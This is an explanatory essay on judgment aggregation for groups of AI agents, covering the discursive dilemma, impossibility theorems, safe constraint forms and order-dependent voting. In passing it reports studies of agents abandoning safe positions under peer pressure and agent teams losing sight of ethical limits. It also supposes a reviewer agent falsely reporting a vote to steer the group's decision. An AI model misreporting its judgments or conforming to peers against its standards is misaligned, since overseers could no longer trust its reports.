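# Can Combining Aligned AI Agents Step by Step Produce Incoherent Results?

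## What it means for a group of aligned agents to be incoherent

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions into one consistent set. The field grew out of puzzles about courts with several judges. It also applies to AI agents, which are systems (mostly built on language models today) that answer questions or take actions in pursuit of a task. According to Slavkovik's *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016), cooperating artificial agents have to agree on what to believe, which goal to pursue, which plan to adopt, and how to divide the work. To settle these questions, developers combine agents by mixing the word predictions of different language models, letting agents vote or take turns on each action of a long task, giving each agent its own part of a task, having agents debate before a vote,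 or setting up panels of AI judges. Voting methods also vary. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares majority votes, votes weighted by each model's stated confidence, and deliberation with or without a duty to reach consensus.

Developers can apply most of these methods piece by piece, with one vote per question or one choice per action. A group that settles each piece separately can produce an overall result that contradicts itself, even if each member alone would have produced an acceptable one.

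### Three reviewers and one software change

Suppose three AI reviewers check a change to a company's software before it goes live. Each judges whether the change is authorised (p), whether it is reversible (q), and whether the company should deploy it (r). Under company policy, r is true exactly when p and q are both true.

| | Authorised (p)? | Reversible (q)? | Deploy (r)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
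| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every reviewer obeys the policy. Reviewer 2 would block the change as irreversible, and Reviewer 3 would block it as unauthorised. But majorities judge that the change is authorised, that it is reversible, and that the company should not deploy it, a combination the policy rules out. A release program that reads only the last column will block the change, while one that reads the first two columns and applies the policy will ship it.

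The *agenda* is the set of linked questions the group must judge. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) defines it formally as a set of propositions and their negations, which here are p, q, r, not-p, not-q and not-r. A member's *judgment set* contains the propositions the member accepts; Reviewer 2's is {p, not-q, not-r}. A *profile* is the list of all members' judgment sets, (J₁, J₂, J₃), and an *aggregation rule* is a function F that turns a profile into one judgment set for the group. Majority voting, for example, accepts a proposition whenever more than half of the members accept it. A *constraint* is a condition linking several judgments or steps, such as the company's policy, and an output is *coherent* if it satisfies all the constraints.

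A *step* is whatever the agents settle in one go, whether that is a question, an action, or a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at a time). Step-by-step aggregation combines the agents' contributions separately at each step. The company could instead have combined complete outputs, for instance by drawing lots among the three finished reviews. Drawing lots is crude, but it would always give a coherent result because each finished review is coherent.

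An agent is *aligned* here if the complete output it produces alone meets the stated requirements. The reviewers might be required to judge each question on the evidence and to follow the policy. They can't be required to be right about everything, because the three reviewers give three different sets of answers, so at least two of them have made a mistake somewhere. Each of them could still have handed in an acceptable review.

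Each vote is ordinary on its own. Reviewers 1 and 2 form the majority for p, and Reviewers 1 and 3 form the majority for q. Only Reviewer 1 belongs to both majorities, so r gets one vote out of three and fails. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, stated the general conditions for this result: the conclusion depends on several separate premises, each member judges the premises and concludes accordingly, a majority supports each premise but not the same majority, and only a minority of the group belongs to all of those majorities.

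With three premises, there can be a majority for each but no one who belongs to all three majorities. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should buy it if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one, yet all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

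### From courts to groups in general

The modern discussion goes back to *Unpacking the Court*, by the law professors Kornhauser and Sager (1986), though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar observations to Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Kornhauser and Sager described a criminal appeal on two grounds, that the police coerced the defendant's confession and that the jury was improperly selected. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes issue by issue, each ground fails by two to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager found this outcome unfair to the defendant but also saw some merit in it, since a court that insists on agreeing about its reasons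 is more likely to treat similar cases alike. They later gave a breach-of-contract example with exactly the reviewers' pattern of votes, and lawyers came to call the problem the doctrinal paradox.

Pettit noticed that this problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, not just in legal settings, so he renamed it the *discursive dilemma*. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them, even though every member is consistent. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group must choose between two procedures, each with a drawback. In a *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion. The reviewers would then deploy the change, against the judgment of two of the three. In a *conclusion-based procedure*, the group votes only on the conclusion. The reviewers would then block the change,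 but the company could not give a reason for blocking it that a majority accepts, because a majority thinks each condition holds.

Mongin (2012) argues that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are different problems. The doctrinal paradox, which lawyers identified, is that two procedures can return opposite verdicts on the same votes. It presupposes that someone has sorted the questions into premises and a conclusion. The discursive dilemma, which later theorists took up, is that majority voting on every question can return a contradictory set of answers. It requires neither that sorting nor an outside rule like the company's policy. In one of List's examples, a government votes on "we can afford a budget deficit", "if we can afford a deficit, we should spend more on health care" and "we should spend more on health care". A third of the members accept all three, a third accept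 only the first, and a third accept only the second. The first two statements pass and the last one fails.

List and Pettit first treated the problem formally in 2002. They proved that on agendas like this one, neither majority voting nor any other rule that shares a few of its basic features can guarantee a coherent result.

A reader commenting on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, an online summary of Pettit's argument, objected that there is no such thing as "the" majority, only a different majority on each question. This correctly describes what the reviewers did, and none of them contradicted themselves. But the release program still has to do something with the answers yes, yes and no. The objection works for groups that merely hold opinions. It is much weaker where other people or programs act on the group's answers, or where the group has to justify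 one answer by pointing to the others.

### Verdicts, probabilities and actions

The reviewers' case involves *contradictory verdicts*, yes-or-no judgments that cannot all be true given the constraints. Another reader of the same summary proposed the natural remedy of using probabilities instead. List and Pettit had deliberately set degrees of confidence aside, since a judgment in their sense is either yes or no. Probabilities may well soften the problem, but they have their own constraints, which a group can also violate.

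Suppose the company assigns one agent to each question, and the three agents give probabilities of 0.9 for authorised, 0.9 for reversible and 0.5 for deploy. Each number looks reasonable by itself. But if authorisation and reversibility are each missing with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one is missing is at most 0.2, so the probability of deploy must be at least 0.8. These are *probabilities that fit no distribution*, because no single assignment of chances to the possible situations yields all three numbers.

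Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, gives an even simpler case. One component of a system puts the chance of a Republican win at 0.6, and another puts the chance of a Democratic win at 0.6, for a total of 1.2. If the system bought bets at those prices, each paying 1 if the named party wins, it would spend 1.20 and get back at most 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Kotawala also tested four specialist agents, each of which estimated the chance that the largest stock-market launch of a US AI startup in 2026 would come from one particular sector. None of them saw that the four sectors covered all the possibilities, and their estimates added up to 2.50.

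The remaining kind of incoherence involves *actions that fit no acceptable plan*. Suppose two agents manage a customer database on an ageing server. Agent A plans to copy the records to a new server and then erase the old one. Agent B plans to leave the records where they are and keep the old server running. Either plan is fine, but if B decides the first step and A the second, nobody copies the records and A erases the only copy. Both plans satisfy the constraint "erase only if copied", but the mixture violates it. The example assumes that A follows its own plan without checking what B did. An agent that checked first would presumably hold off, so the outcome depends heavily on what each agent can see when its turn comes.

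A combined plan can also be acceptable even though it matches no member's plan. Kornhauser and Sager describe three judges with incompatible theories of free speech who rule on a ban on misleading advertisements, a ban on leaflets in public places, and a ban on corporate campaigning in referendums. By majority, the court upholds the first ban and strikes down the other two, a combination that none of the judges would have reached by applying their own theory. Kornhauser and Sager nevertheless call the court consistent, because it will decide the same cases in the same way next time. They reserve "coherent" for the more demanding standard that all decisions follow from one unified set of principles, and they conclude that individually coherent judges can form an incoherent court. For AI agents, the weaker test of whether a plan satisfies the stated constraints is more useful because a program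 can often check it, although somebody has to write the constraints down.

### Error, disagreement and misaligned members

A coherent output can be wrong. If all three reviewers answered yes to everything and the change turned out to be irreversible, the group would be coherent but mistaken. Kornhauser and Sager make the same point about legal systems, which can be coherent without being sound. But contradictory verdicts can't all be true, so if the policy is right, the answers yes, yes and no contain at least one error. The contradiction alone isn't enough to identify the error, and restoring coherence can add another. If the change is in fact authorised but irreversible, the majority answers contain one mistake, about q. If the company then restores coherence by deriving r from the two premises, it gets yes, yes and yes, which is coherent but contains two mistakes. The added mistake, about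 r, sends an irreversible change into production.

Disagreement is also different from incoherence. Majority voting can produce a contradiction only if the reviewers disagree, because if they all gave the same coherent answers, the majority verdicts would be those answers. But most disagreement doesn't produce a contradiction. If Reviewer 3 adopted Reviewer 2's view, the majority would find the change authorised, irreversible and not fit to deploy. Those verdicts are coherent, even though Reviewer 1 would still disagree with the other two.

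The hardest distinction to keep clear is between an incoherent group and one whose members are or become misaligned. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that pass safety tests on their own adopt the opposite position under pressure from their peers. This is a serious failure, but it is misalignment rather than incoherence because the members themselves have changed position. Once they all hold the bad position, a vote among them may be coherent.

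Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored lower on ethics. The paper uses "aligned" in a different sense, to mean adherence to the developer's published specification of how the model should behave, which the researchers scored by degrees. On a task about painkiller sales, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 on a seven-point scale and teams averaged 3.42. This was partly because agents working on narrow sub-problems lost sight of ethical constraints on the whole, which resembles the database example. But a score of 5.16 doesn't show whether the single agents met any fixed standard to begin with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises this problem for research on aligned agents and misaligned groups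 in general, because the studies mean different things by "aligned" and none of them establishes that the members were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

The reviewers' contradiction arises however that is settled. Even if all three are aligned, none influences another, and their votes are counted correctly, the majority verdicts still violate the policy. The example doesn't show how often real agents vote this way, which is an empirical question.

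## The theorems on voting question by question

List and Pettit's 2002 theorem rules out many attempts to fix the reviewers' contradiction by replacing majority voting with another rule, and later theorems rule out more. Such attempts could include requiring two thirds of the votes or giving the company's best reviewer more votes than the others.

### List and Pettit's theorem

The theorem covers any group of two or more members whose agenda contains two separate propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction. The reviewers' agenda qualifies because the policy makes r equivalent to "p and q". The theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

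- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile in which each member's judgment set is complete and coherent.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgment set is also complete and coherent. Complete means that for every question, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
- *Anonymity*: if the members swap judgment sets among themselves, the result stays the same.
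- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No rule meets all four conditions, and the reviewers' votes show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two reviewers accept p, two accept q, and two accept not-r, so the group must accept all three of these or none. If it accepts all three, it violates the policy. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept not-p, not-q and r, which also violates the policy.

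This argument doesn't depend on two out of three being a majority, so it also covers two-thirds rules and even a rule under which the smaller side wins. For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who answers yes to everything and one who answers no to everything. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to not-r, so all three still have equal support. For even groups, they use a profile in which r and not-r have equally many supporters, so the group would have to accept both or neither.

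Systematicity applies to negations too, so it rules out any procedure that makes a yes harder to reach than a no. Suppose the company records a yes only when all three reviewers say yes, and otherwise records a no. For the software change it would record "not authorised, not reversible, do not deploy", which is coherent. This procedure can never produce a contradiction, because all the reviewers accept r exactly when all of them accept both p and q. It satisfies every condition except systematicity.

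Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, point out that the standard examples of the doctrinal paradox all leave this sort of loophole. They suggest that this may be why List and Pettit needed such strong conditions. On the reviewers' agenda, the only rules that decide question by question and respect unanimous votes are *oligarchies*. Under an oligarchy, the group says yes when every member of some fixed subgroup says yes, and it ignores everyone else. This might be acceptable for a release check, but the company would have to record "not authorised" because one reviewer thought so, even if the other two disagreed.

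### Agendas that leave only a dictator

The loophole disappears when the questions have more connections between them. The theorems for this case drop anonymity and replace systematicity with two weaker conditions. *Independence* means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, though how it depends on them may vary between propositions. The *unanimity principle* means that if every member accepts a proposition, so does the group. Dietrich and List (2005, *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*) and, independently, Dokow and Holzman proved that on richly connected agendas, the only rules with universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity are *dictatorships*, in which one fixed member's judgment set is always the group's.

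Adding one question can make an agenda rich enough. Suppose the reviewers must also judge whether the change may go to a test server (s), which the policy allows exactly when the change is authorised or reversible. Dokow and Holzman show that for the four questions p, q, "p and q" and "p or q", only dictatorship remains.

The proof uses *decisive* coalitions. A coalition is decisive for an answer if the group adopts that answer whenever the coalition's members give it and everyone else gives the opposite one. Suppose a coalition is decisive for p. Suppose also that everyone accepts q, the coalition accepts p and therefore r, and everyone else rejects both p and r. The group accepts p because the coalition is decisive for it, and accepts q by unanimity, so it has to accept r. Only the coalition accepted r, so the coalition is decisive for r as well.

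In the same way, a coalition that is decisive for one answer is also decisive for another whenever the first, combined with suitable answers to the remaining questions, entails the second. With only p, q and r, these steps never lead from a no to a yes, so a yes can require everyone's vote while a no requires just one. Adding the test-server question, s, makes such a step possible. If everyone accepts s, then anyone who rejects p must accept q, so a coalition that is decisive for not-p is also decisive for q. Chains of these steps now connect every answer to every other, so the same coalitions are decisive for every answer.

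The rest of the argument uses the original table. Suppose that Reviewers 2 and 3 are decisive together but neither is decisive alone. Reviewer 3 is the only one who rejects p, so p passes. Reviewer 2 is the only one who rejects q, so q passes. Both reject r, so r fails, and the group contradicts itself. So one of them must be decisive alone. The same reasoning applies whenever a decisive coalition splits into two parts. The whole group is decisive by unanimity, and splitting it repeatedly leaves a single decisive member. Dokow and Holzman then show that this member prevails no matter who else agrees.

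That last step has one exception, for constraints that fix only whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, such as "r is true exactly when p and q have the same answer". Under these constraints, a group of three can accept a proposition whenever an odd number of members accept it, and the result will always be coherent. *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue* (2015) confirms that, for yes-or-no questions, this parity rule works for exactly these constraints. Dokow and Holzman call the exception narrow and unattractive, which seems fair, since a proposition passes with one vote out of three but fails with two.

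Unequal votes don't help much either. Dietrich and List show that on agendas like the reviewers', the impossibility result doesn't require anonymity. If systematicity holds, it requires only that no member is a dictator, or an inverse dictator whose every answer the group reverses. If the company gives its best reviewer extra votes, the contradiction therefore remains possible until that reviewer outvotes all the others combined.

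*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) covers which rules for combining answers are coherent without the unanimity principle. Suppose three agents assign three jobs to two machines, X and Y, and neither machine may stand idle. Each agent gives two jobs to X and one to Y, but each picks a different job for Y. A majority vote on each job then sends all three to X. The constraint that three two-way answers may not all be the same has the same form as the requirement that a ranking of three options contain no cycle, which is the requirement in Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on combining rankings. Filmus starts from Mossel's version of that theorem, which lists every coherent rule for this case. The group can copy one agent, do the exact opposite of one agent, or fix in advance that one particular job goes to X and another to Y, whatever the agents think. Filmus extends this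 kind of list to many other constraints, with the main results formalised in Lean, a computer proof checker.

*Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) shows that designers gain little by accepting a voting rule that contradicts itself only very rarely. When agents sort objects into categories and no category may be empty, any object-by-object rule that almost always leaves no category empty is close either to giving some object a constant answer or to copying one agent, perhaps with the categories relabelled. This closeness does not depend on the number of agents. The case of two objects and two categories is an exception. The result assumes that the agents' classifications are drawn independently from one distribution that treats the categories alike and gives every permitted classification some chance. Real AI agents will hardly be independent, since many are built on the same few models.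 A working system may therefore have a low rate of contradictions, but this would be because its agents give similar answers, not because of the voting rule.

### Constraints that majority voting preserves

Many agendas don't force a dictatorship. For yes-or-no questions, Filmus recounts that any such agenda allows at least one of three simple rules: a majority of three members, the parity rule for three members, or a rule for two members that requires both to vote yes on some questions and at least one to vote yes on the others. Most designers would choose majority voting, and there is an exact test for when it is safe.

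The test requires writing the constraint as a set of *clauses*. A clause is one or more *literals* joined by "or", and a literal is a proposition or its negation. Grandi and Endriss, in *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, study which constraints carry over from the members to the group under a given voting rule. For majority voting with an odd number of members, *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) shows that the group is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint if and only if the constraint is equivalent to a set of clauses with at most two literals each.

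The reviewers' policy, r ↔ (p and q), consists of three clauses:

- not-r or p
- not-r or q
- not-p or not-q or r

Majority voting can't violate either of the first two clauses. To violate "not-r or p", one majority would have to accept r and another reject p. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who would then have accepted r and rejected p, contrary to the policy. But three majorities need not share a member. No reviewer belongs to all three majorities for p, q and not-r, so the group violates the third clause even though no individual reviewer does.

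So the reviewers' votes can go wrong only by refusing to deploy a change that they have found authorised and reversible. They can never approve one that they have found unauthorised or irreversible. If the policy were "deploy *only if* authorised and reversible", it would consist of the first two clauses, and yes, yes and no would be a coherent result. Many safety rules have the form "never do A without B" or "never do A and B together", and majority voting preserves all of these.

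Majority voting can violate rules that require something once several conditions hold, or that require at least one of several things. Suppose three agents must choose exactly one of three tools, and each prefers a different one. "At most one tool" breaks down into two-literal clauses about pairs of tools, and majority voting respects it. "At least one tool" is a single clause with three literals, and majority voting violates it because each tool gets only one vote out of three, so the group rejects them all.

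A constraint with a long clause can still be safe if it is equivalent to one with only short clauses. For example, "p or q or r" together with "p or q or not-r" is equivalent to "p or q", which is safe. Nehring and Puppe avoided this issue with a version of the test that looks at sets of judgments instead of clauses. Majority voting is safe when every inconsistent set of judgments on the agenda contains one or two judgments that are inconsistent on their own. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) calls this the median property. The reviewers' agenda lacks it because p, q and not-r can't all hold, though any two of them can.

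The guarantee also depends on the same members voting on every question. In the database example, the constraint "erase only if copied" has just two literals, yet the agents violated it by taking turns. B alone decided whether to copy and A alone decided whether to erase, so no one took part in both decisions. Separate panels for separate questions would have the same weakness if their members didn't overlap.

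### Numerical judgments

Numbers keep a lot of information that yes-or-no votes discard. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) tests whether this reduces the problems, using three experts who forecast a country's productivity (GDP per worker), its number of workers and its GDP. The experts all accept that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
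|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Productivity times workforce equals GDP in each expert's row, but not in either of the group's rows. The median productivity times the median workforce is 2,756 billion, while the median GDP is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, while the average GDP is 3,016 billion.

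Dietrich and List prove that the problem arises whenever some combination of values for three or more variables is impossible but becomes possible if any one of the variables is left out. The GDP example meets this condition, because any two of the three figures are consistent with each other. For such problems, no rule satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and independence together with two further conditions. *Pairwise neutrality* means that if the group is split between two complete sets of estimates and one camp's set wins, the other set would have won had the camps swapped estimates. *Reinforcement monotonicity* means that if a member switches to the group's estimates, the group's estimates do not change.

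Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but if one member then switches from 10 to 15, the average rises. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that averaging is coherent for some constraints, and it is coherent for sums. When one variable is the total of two others, its average always equals the total of their averages. The median can be incoherent for sums. Suppose three agents estimate two costs and their total, in millions, as 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1. The median of each cost is 0, but the median total is 1.

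A reader of *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* argued that the mismatch between an average of products and a product of averages is much smaller than a contradiction between verdicts, and that a more careful calculation can deal with it. The GDP table partly supports this, since the mismatch there is about 2.5 per cent for the averages and 5 per cent for the medians, which a planner could probably tolerate. Any mismatch is a failure under the theorem, but how much a small one matters depends on whether a later step compares the figure with a fixed threshold.

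### Whether every profile has to be allowed

List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable", arguing that a procedure is unsatisfactory if it works only for some combinations of votes. They also assume that every member is coherent, though real members often are not. This assumption makes their theorem stronger, because a rule that fails with coherent members will not do better when incoherent members are allowed too.

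Still, majority voting gives coherent results on many profiles, and List identified an important class of them. In these profiles, the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of members, the one in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the group adopts that member's coherent judgment set. The reviewers can't form such a line. Only Reviewer 1 accepts r, so Reviewer 1 must stand at one end. The vote on p then requires Reviewer 2 to stand next to Reviewer 1, but the vote on q requires Reviewer 3 to stand there.

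Reviewers who differ only in strictness will line up automatically, because a stricter reviewer says yes to fewer things. Reviewers who are strict about different things, such as permissions and rollback plans, may not line up. Unfortunately, a company would want this second kind of panel if it hopes each reviewer will catch what the others miss.

Dietrich and List's 2026 paper has a similar result for numbers. The medians are coherent if, for any two experts, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. Expert 2 doesn't fit this condition, having given the lowest estimate of productivity and the highest of workforce. Dietrich and List also show that as the group grows, the medians converge on the true values, which are coherent, so contradictions fade. This result assumes that members judge independently, are equally reliable, and each have a less than even chance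 of overestimating any variable and a less than even chance of underestimating it. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, because members share evidence and can be misled together. In a more realistic version, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy generally levels off below certainty.

### The case for and against independence

Most of the dispute about these theorems concerns independence. Dietrich and List ask why the group's estimate of GDP should depend only on the members' estimates of GDP, when their views on productivity and employment seem relevant too. Mongin objects to the yes-or-no theorems on the same grounds, arguing that a condition that makes the group ignore its members' reasons is hard to defend when the questions are logically connected. In the reviewers' case, Reviewers 2 and 3 both vote against deployment, but each rejects the other's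 reason. A rule that counts only the votes on r can't take this into account.

The best argument for independence is that it protects against manipulation. Dietrich and List prove that if a rule accepts all profiles and no member can pull the group's answer on a question towards their own by misreporting their judgments, the rule must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Suppose, in the reviewer example, that the company derives r from the majority votes on p and q, so that the change goes live. Reviewer 3 thinks the change is reversible but unauthorised, and so opposes deployment. Reviewer 3 can make q fail and block the deployment by falsely voting that the change is irreversible. If the company had held a separate vote on r, the false vote on q would not have affected the result on r.

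How much manipulation matters for AI agents depends on what they are trying to achieve. If a reviewer reports its honest judgment on each question, the company has no manipulation to guard against. Manipulation would be a more serious worry if developers trained each reviewer on whether the final decision matched its own recommendation. Even then, independence protects against manipulation but can allow contradictions. The two theorems together imply that, on problems like the GDP forecast, no rule can be immune to manipulation and also coherent, anonymous and pairwise neutral.

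In many AI systems, though, independence results from how the system works rather than from anyone choosing it for its merits. A program that decides on each action using only the votes on that action satisfies independence, as does one that picks each token using only the models' probabilities for that token. Mongin's objection then becomes a criticism of the design, and the theorems apply whether or not anyone would defend their conditions. They apply most directly when the agents hold fixed views on all the questions from the start. If the agents see earlier results before they vote again, their later votes may change, and that case needs a separate analysis.

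A step-by-step design doesn't impose systematicity in the same way. The company can require unanimity for irreversible actions and a simple majority for the rest. The theorems relevant to such a system assume only independence and unanimity, and their results depend on the agenda. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, work out exactly which agendas allow independent rules that also treat members equally, avoid oligarchy or give no member a veto. Rules that drop independence have their own drawbacks.

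### Groups that only have to act

Several readers of the online summary of Pettit's argument saw no reason for a group to vote on premises. They said that if the question is whether the defendant broke the contract, the judges should vote only on that, which is the conclusion-based procedure. One added that whoever chooses the questions can control the outcome. If the reviewers voted only on the conclusion and kept no group record on authorisation or reversibility, their decision could not contradict the group's position on either premise, because the group would have none.

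The summary's author replied that some groups don't have this freedom, citing two kinds that Pettit had identified. A committee that must decide a case on stated grounds has to vote consistently with them, and a political movement may lose members if its positions are inconsistent. Slavkovik similarly notes that courts must justify their verdicts with reasons, but she warns that what is desirable in law may not be desirable for artificial agents. An AI panel that only has to say yes or no to a release is under less pressure to be consistent than a court, as long as no auditor or other program relies on its reasons.

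List and Pettit considered letting a group keep its majority judgments without accepting what follows from them. They doubted that such judgments could guide action, because the group would contradict itself as soon as it drew a conclusion. They were more sympathetic to leaving some questions open, but warned that a group that waits for near-agreement on everything may never get anything done.

Voting only on the final action also assumes that the group takes only one action. In a long task, the agents carry out every step they choose, so the group can't treat any step as a mere premise and skip the vote on it. The agents who managed the customer database could not have settled the matter by voting only on whether to erase the old server, because erasing it was acceptable only if someone had copied the records.

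## When earlier decisions bind later ones

Agents on a long task usually carry out one step before they choose the next, so the program that runs them can check each new step against the steps already taken. In the database example, a program that enforced "erase only if copied" would have stopped Agent A from erasing the old server. Letting earlier decisions bind later ones in this way prevents contradictions, but the result can depend on the order in which the group takes up the questions.

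### The reviewers in two orders

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) analyses a simple version of this procedure, the *priority-to-the-past rule*. The group considers propositions one at a time. If the propositions it has already accepted entail an answer to the next question, it adopts that answer regardless of the votes. Otherwise it follows the votes. The result is always consistent, because the group never accepts anything that conflicts with what it accepted earlier.

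Suppose the three reviewers use this rule with majority voting, and the company's policy is settled before they start.

| Order | By vote | Forced by the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | authorised, reversible | deploy | deploy |
| r, p, q | do not deploy, authorised | not reversible | do not deploy |
| r, q, p | do not deploy, reversible | not authorised | do not deploy |

In each row, the forced answer goes against two of the three reviewers. The other three possible orders give the same results, since only the choice of last question matters. The first row also matches Reviewer 1's complete judgment set, the second matches Reviewer 2's, and the third matches Reviewer 3's. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses which reviewer the company follows, even though every reviewer has an equal vote.

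Under the order r, p, q, the company has already decided not to deploy and found the change authorised, and it records the change as irreversible only for that reason. An engineer who read that record might look for a fault that most of the reviewers don't think exists. List thinks the rule is most plausible where some questions are logically prior to others, where the law demands respect for precedent, or where reversing a decision would be too burdensome or damage the group's credibility. Erasing a server fits the last case well. The natural order for the reviewers is to settle the two conditions before the decision, which amounts to the premise-based procedure. A group could also keep the new verdict and revise the old ones, but only if it can still undo them.

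The rule can even produce a decision that every member opposes. List adapts an example of Pettit's in which a government of three must decide whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. Everyone agrees that the government can afford any two of the spending increases without a tax rise, but not all three. Each member wants a different pair, and nobody wants higher taxes. If the vote on taxes comes first, the government rules out a tax rise, approves the increases for education and health care, and then has to refuse the one for defence. If the spending votes come first, all three increases pass by two to one, and the government has to raise taxes.

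### When the order matters

List's main theorem gives the exact condition for this, based on the verdicts the group would give if it considered each proposition in isolation. The group would accept a proposition on the agenda under one order and its negation under another if and only if some consistent set of those verdicts entails the proposition and another consistent set entails its negation. The reviewers' majorities, for example, accept p and q, which together entail r, but they also accept not-r. The procedure is therefore order-dependent in this strong sense exactly when voting on everything at once would have produced a contradiction. The same holds for a single agent whose first reactions to the separate questions conflict.

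A milder kind of order-dependence can remain when the separate verdicts are consistent but leave some questions open. Suppose ten reviewers accept a proposition only if more than two thirds of them support it. Six reviewers accept p, q and r, two accept only p, and two accept only q. Both p and q pass with eight supporters each, but r has six and not-r has four, so neither passes. If the group considers r last, after accepting p and q, the policy forces it to accept r, but if it considers r first, it leaves the question open and never returns to it.

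Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List derives from the 2002 impossibility theorem that no rule that treats members equally and applies the same test to every proposition can guarantee both an answer to every question and the same result whatever order the questions are decided in. This assumes that members may hold any coherent views. If they line up from strict to lenient, as in the profiles described earlier, majority voting gives the same result in every order.

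A group that is willing to leave some questions open can avoid contradictory results by requiring a supermajority. With three questions, a threshold of more than two thirds of the votes is enough, because fewer than a third of the members reject each accepted answer, so at least one member accepts them all. With m questions, the threshold has to exceed (m − 1)/m. For ten questions that is more than nine tenths, which lets a tenth of the members block any answer.

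Order-dependence can also let members manipulate the result. In the government example, a member who cares most about defence would want the spending votes first. If the tax vote comes first anyway, followed by education, health care and defence, the member who wants more for health care and defence can falsely vote against health care. That increase then fails, which leaves room for defence. List proves that nobody can gain by misreporting if every order would give the same result on the members' honest votes, extra support never hurts a proposition, and members prefer results closer to their own views. The converse is false, because the result may depend on the order even when no single member has the deciding vote.

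For AI agents, the more practical worry is probably the program that schedules the votes. Even if the program has no aims, a developer who lists the questions in some convenient order has still influenced the outcome. *Judgments aggregation by a sequential majority procedure* (Peleg and Zamir, 2018) presents a procedure that follows the majority as much as possible, but it also takes the order as given.

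### Plans that nobody proposed

Binding decisions protect only the constraints that somebody has written down. Suppose three agents plan a night's maintenance on three servers that back each other up. Each agent wants to shut down two servers and leave one running, but each would leave a different one. If they vote on each server separately, every shutdown passes two to one, and the service goes offline. If the company had written down "leave at least one server running", the program would have blocked the last shutdown, and the server voted on last would have stayed up.

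Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, study this pattern in referendums. When voters decide three propositions separately, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. In the server example, nobody proposed YYY, so it ties for last place with the four other plans that nobody proposed. Brams and colleagues also construct an election with 13 voters and three offices. The winning combination takes each office by seven votes to six, but it is the only one of the eight possible combinations that no voter chose.

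In 1990, about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County voted on 28 propositions, and none of them chose the combination of answers that won in the county. Because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers, this is not very surprising. Three related propositions on environmental bonds make a better test. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6 per cent of voters supported, while 26 per cent voted yes on all three and 25 per cent voted no on all three. Similarly, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, though only 18 per cent of its members voted for both.

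Brams and colleagues point out that voters might still prefer a combination that nobody chose to the alternatives. They prove that, with three yes-or-no questions, separate majority votes always select the combination that agrees with the most individual votes. In the server example, YYY matches six of the nine votes, while each agent's own plan matches only five. But counting matches makes sense only if the value of one answer doesn't depend on the others. That may be roughly true of unrelated purchases, but it is clearly false for the servers, where the third shutdown does far more harm than the first two.

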